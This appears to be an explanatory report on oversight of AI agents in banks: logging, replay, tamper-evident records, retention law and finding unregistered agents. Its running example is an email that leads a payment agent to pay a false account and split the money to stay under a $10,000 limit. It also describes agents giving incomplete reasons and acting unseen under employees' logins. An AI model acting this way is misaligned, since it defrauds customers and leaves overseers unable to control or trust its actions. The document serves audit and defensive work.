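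The researchers used a cautious selection of fields, so a bank that switches on the optional text should do better. The runs were also synthetic. The real problem is harder in one respect, because each faulty run ended with an automatic check that detected the wrong record, whereas all five of the repair agent's payments would have the status "success".

### What can replay still show?

Replay means running the agent again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the original records. The same input may not produce the same action, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. The model, the customer's records or the agent's memory may also have changed since the original run.

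Khatchadourian distinguishes two ways to rerun an agent. In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again, so a different result could come from the agent or from new data. In a controlled replay, the tester supplies the stored replies, so new data can't change the result. But the agent may make a call it didn't make before, for which the tester has no stored reply. Either way, a payment agent has to run in a test copy of the systems so that it doesn't send the money again.

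*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested how repeatable current agents are by running GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases about suspicious transactions and faulty financial data in July 2026. On average, 94% to 95% of runs matched the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% matched the most common sequence of tool calls, including each call's details and reply. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same tools in the same order all three times, but one run worded a search differently and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. An auditor who compared only the final answers would have missed this difference.

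The number of runs also matters. If an agent makes the usual decision with probability p and one other decision the rest of the time, the chance that k runs all agree is:

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.9, three runs all agree 73% of the time and eight runs all agree 43% of the time, so a supplier's report of perfect agreement over three runs is weak evidence of consistency.

Comparing logs from repeated runs can't reveal something missing from all of them. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the logs of 48 runs, and the logs still agreed perfectly. Checking them against a second record, made by the software that carried out the calls, revealed every deletion. A bank should therefore have the payment system keep its own log of the agent's requests, in addition to protecting both logs against alteration.

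Replay is most useful for testing causes. Suppose the examiner replays case R-5521 with the stored replies 20 times, and the agent pays the false account in 18 of them. Without the email, it never does. With the email and the old instructions, it still chooses the false account but asks a supervisor to approve a single payment of $48,000. These results are invented, but similar ones would show that the email caused the agent to choose the wrong account and the new instructions caused it to split the payment.

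This works only if the bank can still run model version 4.1. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the examiner can test how the current agent would behave, which may help prevent another fraud, but has only the stored records to reconstruct this one.

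## What makes logs reliable evidence, and how long must they be kept?

A log is reliable evidence if an outsider can detect later changes to it and if a system the agent doesn't control recorded the same events. A hash chain makes changes easy to detect but doesn't provide that independent record. How long a bank must keep its logs depends on the agent's job, usually from six months to six years. For the payment repair agent, US law requires the bank to keep details of the payments for five years, but may not require it to keep the records that explain them.

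### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident, which means that anyone who checks the log can detect later changes. The software gives each record a fingerprint, or hash, computed from the record's content and the previous record's fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the function that produces the fingerprint. A bank would use a standard function such as SHA-256, which makes it impossible in practice to create two different records with the same fingerprint.

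A toy function is enough to show the principle. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the record, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The first record has no predecessor, so it starts from 0. Three records from the $48,000 fraud then look like this:

| Record | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent saves an account number ending 4471 | 7 × 0 + 4,471 = 4,471 | 483 |
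| 2 | Limit in force: $10,000 | 7 × 483 + 10,000 = 13,381 | 420 |
| 3 | Payment released: $9,600 | 7 × 420 + 9,600 = 12,540 | 576 |

Suppose the manager who set the limit later edits record 2 to show $5,000, so that the payment system seems to have malfunctioned. The fingerprint for record 2 should now be 405, but the one in the log is still 420. If the manager changes that to 405, the fingerprint for record 3 should be 471, but it is still 576.

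The manager can fix this by changing the last fingerprint as well. All three records then agree, and nobody could detect the edit from the log alone. A real hash function doesn't prevent this, because the function is public and a computer can recalculate millions of fingerprints in seconds. So the bank has to give the latest fingerprint to somebody the log's administrators don't control, such as internal audit or an outside timestamping service. If internal audit holds the number 576, a chain that ends in 471 is not the original. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes storing fingerprints on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, but a bank that trusts its auditors may not need one.

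Somebody can still alter, undetected, any record made since the bank last lodged a fingerprint. The repair agent finished its work on the false invoice at 09:18. If the bank lodges a fingerprint every hour, on the hour, somebody had 42 minutes to alter the records. If it lodges one only at midnight, they had nearly 15 hours.

### Events that never reach the log

The three-record chain would pass every check even if the agent had made a fourth tool call that its software failed to record. Numbering the records doesn't reveal the missing call. In the design that Guda and colleagues describe, the log numbers each event when it arrives, so the numbers have a gap if an event is deleted but not if it never arrived.

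*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. The test was small and the faults were artificial, but a hash chain would miss such faults at any scale because it only protects the entries it receives.

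The paper also points out that one authentic record of an action, together with a complete list of the agent's permissions, can prove that the agent exceeded its authority. To prove that it never did, the bank needs independent records that would have shown any violation, because a clean log is not enough. If a bank tells an examiner that its repair agent has never released more than $10,000 at once, the examiner should ask for the payment system's log as well as the agent's.

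### Write-once storage, second records and receipts

Write-once storage prevents changes to records, while a hash chain only detects them. No one, including an administrator, can alter or delete a record until its retention period ends, so the manager could not have edited the limit. But write-once storage also preserves false records, and like a hash chain, it can't supply missing ones.

A record held by the receiving system fills that gap. The repair agent can't release money without sending a request to the payment queue, so the queue's log will include the request whatever the agent's own software recorded. The two logs are most useful when compared. In a fictional example from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800, a discrepancy that neither record would reveal on its own.

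The queue's log still wouldn't show which email the account number came from. Inside a bank, the same administrators may also run both systems, in which case the second record adds less assurance than it seems to.

Signed receipts are meant to deal with the question of who controls the record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello that works as follows:

1. The agent sends a request to a service, along with a token that shows its authority.
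2. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and fingerprints of the request and the reply.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and signs it with its own secret key.
4. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log, which independent witnesses also sign.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the agent's token and decrypts them.

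Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt, because they don't have the service's key. Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipts if it avoids participating services, that a service can collude with whoever runs the agent, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. An owner who loses the decryption key can no longer read old receipts.

The bank owns most of the systems the repair agent uses, so a receipt from its payment queue is only as independent as the staff who hold the queue's key. A receipt from the payment network would be stronger evidence, and the network already sends confirmations that serve much of the same purpose.

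*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a simpler receipt, a QR code issued by a gateway between the agent and other systems. In its tests, 97% of the codes could still be verified after being screenshotted or cropped. But the same secret key creates and checks the receipts, so the bank could forge one. A receipt would help a customer who presents it to the bank that issued it, but would do little to convince an examiner who suspects the bank.

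For a payment agent, a bank can sensibly keep the payment system's own log in write-once storage and send the agent's fingerprints to internal audit every hour. The bank doesn't need a public log for that.

### How long must a bank keep the logs?

The duties in this table are all binding law, but most of them predate AI agents and apply because of what the agent does.

| Law | Agents it affects | What the firm must keep | Minimum period |
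|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk ones, such as those that assess individuals' creditworthiness | The system must be able to record events automatically | None; the capability must last for the system's lifetime |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | The same, for the provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months; banks keep them with their financial-law documentation |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | The same, for the deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months; banks keep them with their financial-law documentation |
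| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Those working for US securities brokers and dealers | Daily trade records; order records; business communications | Six years for daily trade records, three for the others |
| Regulation B | Those involved in US credit decisions | Applications, recorded information used to evaluate them, notices and reasons | 25 months for consumers, generally 12 for businesses |
| US Bank Secrecy Act rules | Those that send money, check identities or review suspicious activity | Details of wire transfers of $3,000 or more; identity records; suspicious activity reports and supporting documents | Five years, counted from account closure for customers' identity details |
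| EU anti-money-laundering law | The same kinds in the EU | Identity checks and transaction records | Five years after the customer relationship ends |
| EU trading rules (MiFID II and MiFIR) | Those that place or handle orders for investment firms | Orders and transactions; recorded calls and messages about them | Five years; up to seven for calls and messages if the regulator asks |

#### The AI Act

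Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, governs how high-risk systems are designed. Their logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act lists specific information that logs must contain, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain biometric systems. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties apply from December 2027.

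Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Financial institutions must keep them "as part of the documentation" that financial services law requires. Article 19 has the same provision for institutions that are providers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

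That provision sets no retention period of its own, but a bank would be unwise to read it as permission to keep logs for less than six months. It may well need to keep them longer, since many financial rules require five years. Banks should also be able to show that the logs exist. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the evidence deployers tend to lack.

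#### SEC Rule 17a-4

The US securities rule *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, published in the eCFR, requires firms to keep records easily accessible for the first two years. It applies to brokers and dealers, so it would cover a trading agent in a bank's brokerage arm but not the payment repair agent.

Until 2022, firms that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then added an alternative, according to its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). A firm can now use an ordinary system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail, which must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must be able to recreate the original record. A hash chain alone wouldn't be enough, because it can show that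 a record has changed but can't restore the original.

WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule's audit trail applies to the records a firm has to keep, not to drafts or every intermediate version. A firm therefore doesn't have to store everything an agent does. An agent's order is clearly a required record, but the searches it ran before placing the order may not be.

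Messages are harder to classify. Firms must keep communications, including internal ones, that relate to their "business as such". An agent's email to a client about a trade would qualify, but it is unclear whether a message between two agents is an internal communication or just part of how the software runs. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that a proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test was on the SEC's agenda for October. Brokers would do well to keep agents' messages about orders until the SEC settles the question.

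#### The payment repair agent

If the repair agent's bank is in the United States and sent the five $9,600 payments by wire, each payment is above the $3,000 threshold, so the bank must keep the amount, the date, the payment instructions and the recipient's bank for five years. That record shows where the money went, but it doesn't include the agent's search, the note in its memory or the version of its instructions.

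The bank would probably also have to report the fraud as suspicious activity and keep the supporting documents for five years after filing. The agent's logs could be among those documents, but only if they still exist when somebody discovers the fraud. A bank that deletes tool-call logs after 30 days could lose them before the real supplier complains about the unpaid invoice. The bank would be safer keeping an action's evidence trail for as long as it keeps the record of the action, although privacy law may limit how much of the content it can keep.

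### Can a log supply the reasons for refusing credit?

When a US lender refuses credit, it must tell the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from a standard checklist unless those were the true reasons. As Guda and colleagues explain, the Bureau withdrew that warning in May 2025, but the rule behind it remains, unchanged by the Bureau's 2026 amendments to Regulation B.

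Guda and colleagues' paper reports that when the lender with the identity-checking agents tried to meet this standard, none of its agent frameworks natively produced a record fit for a credit-refusal notice. One agent retrieved documents, another reasoned about them, and a third combined the results into a recommendation to pass, refer or reject the applicant. Their logs were good enough for finding software faults, but staff couldn't trace the entries back to individual applicants.

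The team fixed this by attaching the applicant's case number to every tool call and recording what the agents passed to one another as well as what each model produced. Internal auditors could then reconstruct all the tool calls in a case. In the published version of the design, a case with incomplete evidence goes to a person before the decision takes effect, so the lender finds the gap before it has to write the letter.

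A complete log can still record a bad decision. One lender had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but nobody had yet approved the new policy for its agents' document store, so the agents kept applying the old one. Internal auditors noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The agents now record which version of the policy they use.

This experience all comes from one US deployment, described by people who worked on it. The process it replaced handled about 100 cases a day. The operational records are confidential, so outsiders can't check the account, and the reviews that found the new records satisfactory were internal. Other frameworks may do better, and suppliers may since have improved theirs. The finding is still plausible, because developers of a general-purpose framework have no particular reason to organise its logs around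 US credit law.

Human reviewers also left poor records before the agents were introduced. They wrote unstructured notes in several systems, and some of their decisions couldn't be reconstructed.

Models' explanations often omit factors that influenced their decisions, so a lender that copies an agent's stated reasons into its letter may give the applicant false reasons. It is safer to let the agent collect the facts and have fixed rules or a tested scoring model make the decision. The lender can then take its reasons from the factors that the rules or model actually used.

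### Privacy and complete records

A complete log conflicts with the data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits organisations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. The repair agent might open ten customer emails to find one account number, and the nine irrelevant ones may mention somebody's illness or divorce. An investigator would want all ten, because the irrelevant emails help to show why the agent chose the tenth.

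The GDPR allows a bank to keep data that another law requires it to keep, so the bank can keep high-risk agents' logs for the AI Act's six-month minimum. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes that minimum as a baseline for retention schedules. No such rule covers the nine emails, so the bank needs its own justification for storing them.

The log can also be a risk, because it gathers data from every system the agent reads, and engineers and suppliers often have access to it to fix faults. If the agent reviews suspicious payments, its log may show that the bank has filed a suspicious activity report, a fact that US law forbids banks to reveal.

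A bank can keep only fingerprints, times and case numbers in the widely readable log, and put the originals in restricted storage that investigators can open with a second person's approval. The bank also logs each time somebody opens the originals.

Plain fingerprints can leak information, though. A ten-digit account number has only 10 billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can compute a fingerprint for each of them within seconds. Anyone with the log could find the number by trying them all. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each item before computing its fingerprint:

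fᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ cᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ fᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the content and sᵢ is the random number. Both stay in restricted storage, and only fᵢ goes into the chain. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes cᵢ and sᵢ but keeps fᵢ, so the chain still passes its checks. *aiAuthZ* similarly clears the encrypted contents of old records but keeps the records.

This also makes write-once storage easier to reconcile with privacy law, because the bank can store the fingerprints permanently and still delete the originals. But it needs the originals to write a loan refusal letter, so it should base their deletion date on how long disputes usually take to surface, and suspend deletion when an investigation begins.

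### Logs held by a supplier

If a supplier runs the agent, the bank may not have the logs. Article 26(6) of the AI Act covers only logs under the deployer's control. The supplier, as the provider, must also keep logs, but the Act's minimum is six months, and a dispute about a loan can easily start later.

US brokers have had a similar problem with cloud storage. A company that holds a broker's records must file an undertaking with the SEC to help regulators get access to them. The 2022 amendments created a lighter undertaking for cloud providers, but it is available only if the broker can reach its records without the provider's help, including help decrypting them. SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, complains in its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) that some cloud providers refuse to give the undertakings, and asks the SEC to drop the requirement.

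SIFMA is right that the requirement can discourage firms from using modern storage. But dropping it would leave regulators more dependent on contracts between brokers and suppliers, which may not help if the broker has failed or is in dispute with the supplier.

The simplest solution is for the supplier to send the bank a copy of the logs every day. If the supplier refuses because the logs reveal how its product works, it could send cryptographic hashes of them each day and agree to produce the originals on request. The bank could then detect any later change, although the supplier could still lose the originals or leave events out. The only part the bank can always record itself is the tool calls that reach its own systems.

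### What does it cost to store every tool call?

Storage costs less than people might expect, provided the bank avoids storing the same text repeatedly. An agent's model usually receives the whole history of the case again at each step. If each of n steps adds k kilobytes and the log stores the full input every time, the total for one case is:

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1)/2

If the log stores each new piece once and refers back to it afterwards, the total is only k × n.

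The larger bank's repair agent handles 2,000 payments a day. If each payment takes 30 steps and each step adds 20 kilobytes, logging all the accumulated material again at every step takes 9.3 megabytes per payment, or about 34 terabytes over five years. Storing each piece only once takes 0.6 megabytes per payment, or about 2.2 terabytes over five years. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the full five years of logs would cost about $680 a month with the repetition and $44 without it. Backups and fast searching would add to both costs, but a bank that can afford the agent can also afford this storage.

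Changing the systems that produce the logs is harder. Guda and colleagues had to alter every tool to accept a case number and then retest it. Searching the records took little computation, because the software needs to read only the events with the relevant case number, however large the whole log is. A bank that requires case numbers before it builds or buys its tools avoids most of the rework.

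## How can a bank find agents that nobody registered?

A bank has to run several searches and compare the results, because every search misses some kinds of agent. Agents that work under an employee's login are the hardest to find, since the logs record their actions as the employee's own. Comparing two searches also gives a rough estimate, usually too low, of how many agents both missed. Refusing logins to agents without a register entry keeps some unregistered agents out, though it can push staff towards tools the bank can't see.

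### How agents escape the register

Staff build many unregistered agents for their own convenience. Suppose a clerk at the fictional bank, without buying or installing anything, uses its office software to build an agent that reads refund requests and enters the refunds under her login. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a computer security non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security staff across industries. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting tools (51%) and on AI platforms where staff can build their own assistants (47%).

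Suppliers also bring in unregistered agents. APRA (2026), Australia's financial supervisor, examined some of the country's largest banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and reported that AI is increasingly embedded in software, platforms and developer tools. Organizations that buy these products may not notice the AI. The US tax agency, the IRS, pays the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they hadn't known the service used AI.

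Pilots also keep running after their end date because the team moves to other work and nobody switches off the login. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

Developers often run coding agents under their own logins. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that these agents leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved. Some of those scripts call an AI model, so one unregistered agent can produce another without anyone deciding to build it.

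Some teams know they should register their agents but put it off. If a clerk can build an agent in an afternoon and approval takes six weeks, she has a reason to start using it before it is approved. Others misread the rules. IRS officials responsible for missing entries told GAO that they knew about the agency's AI governance process but didn't know it applied to AI from contractors. Staff at an American bank could easily make a similar mistake and assume that agents don't need to be registered, because the guidance on model risk excludes them.

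### What each search finds and misses

A bank can learn from a staff survey what an agent is for and who relies on it, which logs rarely show. But a survey misses agents whose owners keep quiet about them. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees avoided revealing when they had used AI. A survey also misses agents whose owners don't realise they have one. Baron (2026) reports in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* that 63% of organisations agreed their teams describe agents inconsistently. The bank should therefore ask employees whether any software enters or changes data on their behalf. The refund clerk might answer yes to that even if she didn't think she ran an AI agent.

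Purchase and expense records show subscriptions to AI tools and bills from model providers, including small ones that staff pay by card and claim back. They don't show free tools or AI features inside software the bank already pays for. Keyword searches of contracts may also fail, IRS procurement officials told GAO, because contracts describe the result the agency wants and not the technology that produces it. An official who had tested such searches still thought they were feasible, and GAO suggested choosing the keywords with the agency's AI specialists.

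Service accounts and permission grants are a good place to look for agents left over from forgotten pilots. The bank lists every service account and every token that lets an application act in an employee's account, then asks what each is for. But a large bank has thousands of service accounts, most for ordinary software, and one shared account can hide several agents. The search also misses agents that use an employee's login.

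Traffic to model providers shows which of the bank's computers contact companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It can expose a developer's home-made agent that has no contract or service account. Canale and Soulis describe several blind spots:

- The agent may use a model on the developer's own computer, so nothing crosses the network.
- It may go through an intermediary with an unfamiliar name.
- A laptop at home may connect without passing through the bank's network.
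- An approved program and an unapproved script that call the same provider look alike, because the network log doesn't show which program made the connection.

The clerk's agent would escape as well if the office software's supplier calls the model from its own data centre.

Audit logs of office software are the best way to find an unregistered agent. Depending on the product and its settings, they can record who created an automation, who shared it and which other systems it connects to. Each log covers only its supplier's products, and an agent may have been created before the logs begin. Suppliers are trying to cover other companies' products too. Microsoft (2026) sells a registry called Agent 365 and in May began previewing a connection that automatically lists agents built on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. This is useful for a bank that builds on all three, but it won't list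 agents on platforms that nobody has connected.

A bank can search its code repositories, where developers store and share programs, for software libraries that call AI models, stored instructions to a model, and configuration files that list an agent's tools. The search finds agents before they go live and usually identifies the developer. It also finds many abandoned experiments, because code in a repository may not be running anywhere. A working agent can be a few dozen lines long, and the search will miss it if the developer keeps the code on a laptop.

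A bank can use vendor questionnaires to find agents inside products and learn which model a supplier uses. The bank should ask whether the product can take actions, whether that feature is on by default, and whether the supplier will announce changes. A supplier can truthfully answer that its product lets customers build agents but not know that a refund clerk at the bank has built one. The answers also go out of date with the next software release.

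A bank can also scan staff laptops for traces of agents. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left traces in all six of the places that Canale and Soulis examined, including its installation files and history folders. A short home-made script left only two traces, a connection to a model provider and the commands it was running, and both disappear when the script stops. A scanner that recognises named products will miss the home-made script. Microsoft's scanner, for example, started with only OpenClaw, and the company planned to add other widely used agents.

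### Why can't the logs tell an agent from an employee?

If the refund clerk's account shows 60 refunds between nine and five, she, a fixed script or her agent could have entered them. Two hundred refunds in a minute would rule out a person but not a script, and an agent that pauses between cases looks like a person.

This problem is common. In Baron's survey for the Cloud Security Alliance, 31% of organisations had agents that operated under a human user's identity, and 68% couldn't "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The 68% includes organisations that can distinguish them fairly well, so it overstates how many can't tell them apart at all. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, sponsored the survey.

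Canale and Soulis explain why cleverer analysis of behaviour may not help. They imagine an agent that contacts an AI model and then runs commands on a computer, and a "behavioural twin", the same program contacting an ordinary web service instead. If the two behave identically, a detector that uses only behavioural data must flag both or neither.

The researchers tested this with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, all run five times on one Windows computer. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Their own program, which also checks which outside service is involved, flagged no twins and detected every agent in most runs. The test was too small to rank detectors, and the researchers accept that finer details such as the timing between a model's reply and the next command might separate agents from scripts.

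Their program also missed an intermittently running agent in about two of every three scans. Repeated scans would help. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of finding it, the chance that all eight hourly scans would miss it is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. An agent that runs for ten seconds at each month-end would be much harder to catch.

A bank's payment log usually contains less information than these researchers had, because it doesn't show which program took an action. Giving the agent its own login would solve this, but the bank has to find the agent first. Until then, investigators can compare the payment log with the office software's audit log. If an automation ran at 10:02 and a clerk's account entered a refund at 10:02, they have good reason to ask the clerk about it.

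### How many agents has nobody found?

A bank can estimate how many unregistered agents it has by comparing the results of two searches. Biologists use the same method to count animals they can't see, and epidemiologists use it to count unreported cases of disease.

Suppose the bank's search of service accounts and permission grants finds 120 agents, and its staff survey finds 90. Sixty agents are in both lists. The account search therefore found 60 of the survey's 90 agents, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the agents in the bank, its 120 agents are two thirds of the total:

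estimated total = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The bank has seen 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents, so about 30 remain unseen.

Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of the estimate that corrects for small samples. For the bank, this version gives almost the same total, with a 95% range of about 161 to 198, so between 11 and 48 agents would be unseen.

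That range is valid only if the set of agents does not change between the searches, the searches are independent, and each search is equally likely to find every agent. Staff must also match the two lists correctly. If an agent is listed as "payment helper" in the survey and "svc-0147" in the account list, the bank may count it twice. Missing ten of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 180 to 216.

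The last assumption is the least realistic. Both searches will find an agent with a project team, a budget and its own login much more easily than one that an employee built alone. The invented figures below give the same counts as before, but for a bank that has 250 agents.

| Type of agent | Agents in the bank | Found by account search | Found by survey | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
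| Hard to find | 150 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| All | 250 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

Agents that are easy to find make up most of the overlap, so both searches look more thorough than they are. The bank would believe it had found 150 of 180 agents, or 83%, when it had found only 60%. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* describes the same weakness in disease registers, where severe cases are more likely to reach every list and make reporting seem more complete than it is.

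Estimating the groups separately gives 90 × 60 / 54 = 100 easy agents and 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 hard ones, which add up to the true total of 250. But the bank would have to group agents by something it can observe, such as whether they have their own login. The estimate for the hard group would also be very uncertain because it is based on only six matches.

A better remedy is to make one of the searches equally likely to find every agent. According to *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019), the estimate isn't biased if the chance of being found varies in only one of two otherwise independent lists. The bank could pick teams at random and go through all their work in person. If this found 36% of the easy-to-find agents and the same share of the hard-to-find ones, it would again find 90, but only about 43 of them would also be in the account search.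 The estimate would be about 250.

A third search lets the bank check whether the first two depend on each other, and the review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. The bank can also make searches depend on each other by the way it runs them. If it sends the survey only to people who own service accounts, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if one search covers only bought agents and the other mostly agents built in-house, because few agents will turn up in both.

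The estimate cannot account for agents that both searches are certain to miss. It would still be 180 if developers were running a thousand scripts on their laptops under their own logins and none of those developers answered the survey.

### How incomplete are real lists?

Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for a bank's agents. The available surveys instead record whether people use or encounter unapproved AI. *Financial firms face shadow AI risk, Nutanix finds* (Mitchell, 2026) covers a survey of IT executives in finance. FF News' *New Smarsh UK Survey Shows AI Adoption Surges in Financial Services* (2026) and HRreview's *UK financial services employees call for AI transparency and safeguards* cover a survey of ordinary staff. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey and one in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* include other industries.

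| Sponsor | Who answered | What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutanix, which sells cloud software (2026) | Finance IT executives, within a survey of 1,600 executives in 15 countries | AI applications or agents that employees brought in outside IT | 66% encounter them |
| Smarsh, which sells tools for archiving communications | 2,000 UK employees in finance and insurance | Public AI tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot | 37% use them frequently |
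| Token Security, which sells agent security (2026) | 418 IT and security staff across industries | Previously unknown agents discovered in the past year | 82% found some |
| Cybernews, a security news site (2025) | More than 1,000 US employees across industries | AI tools the employer hasn't formally approved | 59% use them |

The Nutanix result is the most relevant to banks, but it combines agents with other AI applications, and an executive who had encountered just one unapproved chatbot could answer yes. Mitchell doesn't report how many of the 1,600 worked in finance. The Smarsh survey covered public tools, some of which the employer may have approved, so the 37% may include approved use. Three of the four sponsors sell products that address the problem, and Token Security helped write its questionnaire.

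Token Security's survey also found that 68% of respondents were highly confident they could see their agents, while 82% had discovered unknown ones, so at least half must have reported both. Both can be true, because an organisation that searches well will discover more agents, though the Cloud Security Alliance treats the two findings as a contradiction. The 82% figure would be more informative if the survey had also measured how many unknown agents respondents found and how hard they had looked.

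Audits of US federal agencies provide firmer evidence because GAO's staff examined the agencies' AI inventories directly. Federal law requires these inventories, which cover uses of AI in general, not only agents. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. The IRS had left out ID.me's identity checks and several tools that contractors supplied to its criminal investigators. The investigators planned to add seven entries once the rules were clearer.

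GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Procurement staff had not reviewed the agency's existing contracts for AI, so more uses may be missing. The team that maintained the inventory had lost over three quarters of its staff in 2025. Investigators worried that entries would reveal sensitive methods, so GAO suggested a brief entry in the main list and a separate, restricted list for the details. The same arrangement would suit a bank's agents for detecting fraud by its own staff.

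The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026). Because of staff turnover and missing documentation, SBA officials couldn't determine why the agency hadn't published one earlier.

GAO's older results are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2023, GAO reported that five of 20 agencies' AI inventories for the 2022 financial year were comprehensive, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

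GAO has shown that legally required lists can be incomplete. Its reviews don't give an omission rate that a bank could apply to its own register, because the auditors came across the missing tools during their work and didn't estimate how many others there were.

### Should a bank block unregistered agents or search for them?

The strongest preventive control is to refuse a service account, token or key to any agent that isn't in the register. This would catch most formal projects at the start, but not the refund agent, which needs no new credentials. For agents like this, the bank can configure its office software so that staff can build assistants that read their own documents, but can't connect one to a payment system until they register it.

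Expiry dates limit how many forgotten pilots can still log in. If five pilots a month finish without anyone switching them off, 60 will still have working logins after a year. If each login expires three months after the pilot should have ended, there will never be more than about 15. The bank should warn each pilot's owner before the login expires.

APRA wants institutions to do more to prevent unapproved AI use. It found that many of those it examined relied on policies, or on detecting such use afterwards, instead of technical restrictions that staff couldn't bypass. APRA also wrote in its letter that it expects them to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses.

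Canale and Soulis object that blocking without visibility only pushes people towards less visible channels. They cite a modelling study in which banning employees' own AI tools left almost as much risk as doing nothing. Their program shows the user a notice about the bank's policy and records the user's acknowledgement, but never blocks an agent.

Strictly blocking unregistered agents is likely to backfire when an employee only wants help with a draft. The employee can use a public chatbot on a personal phone instead, where the bank sees nothing and may lose customer data. An agent that releases payments has to connect to the bank's own systems, so a block at the payment queue is much harder to avoid, at least if the bank also stops agents from using employees' logins. It makes sense to be strict about write access and lenient about the rest.

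Quick registration also weakens the objection. The Financial Stability Board describes banks that "certify" a reusable agent for use within defined boundaries and record those boundaries in the inventory. A second team could then adopt the agent without a full review, as long as its use stays within those boundaries.

Detection is still necessary for everything that gets past the gate, and it matters more if agents create other agents. Canale and Soulis model this by tracking the number of unapproved tools, which include scripts and automations as well as agents:

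tools next month = tools now × (1 − share retired + rate at which tools create tools) + tools that staff create

In one illustration, existing tools create new ones at a rate of 10% a month. If the organisation retires 5% of its tools each month, the total grows by at least 5% a month, even if staff create nothing. If it retires 15%, and each employee creates one tool every two months, the total levels off at ten per employee. A bank can deliberately retire only the tools it has found. The researchers chose the illustration's values to show the threshold, and they know of no measurement of how fast tools really create tools.

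Searches for unregistered agents should add what they find directly to the register. *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes software that regularly compares the sources of AI activity logs with the register. If a source has no entry, the software creates one with the status "pending review" and prompts an administrator to find an owner and assess the risk. It also records every scan, including those that find nothing, so the bank can later show that it searched. The software misses agents that send no logs to the monitored systems.

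An amnesty can encourage employees to register hidden agents. The bank promises not to discipline anyone for registering late during a set period, say 60 days. The promise shouldn't cover theft or deliberate misuse of customer data. Agents that only read data can keep running while the bank reviews them, but those that can move money should need a person's approval for every payment until the review is finished. The argument for an amnesty is an inference from how many people conceal their use of AI, and nobody has tested it in banks.

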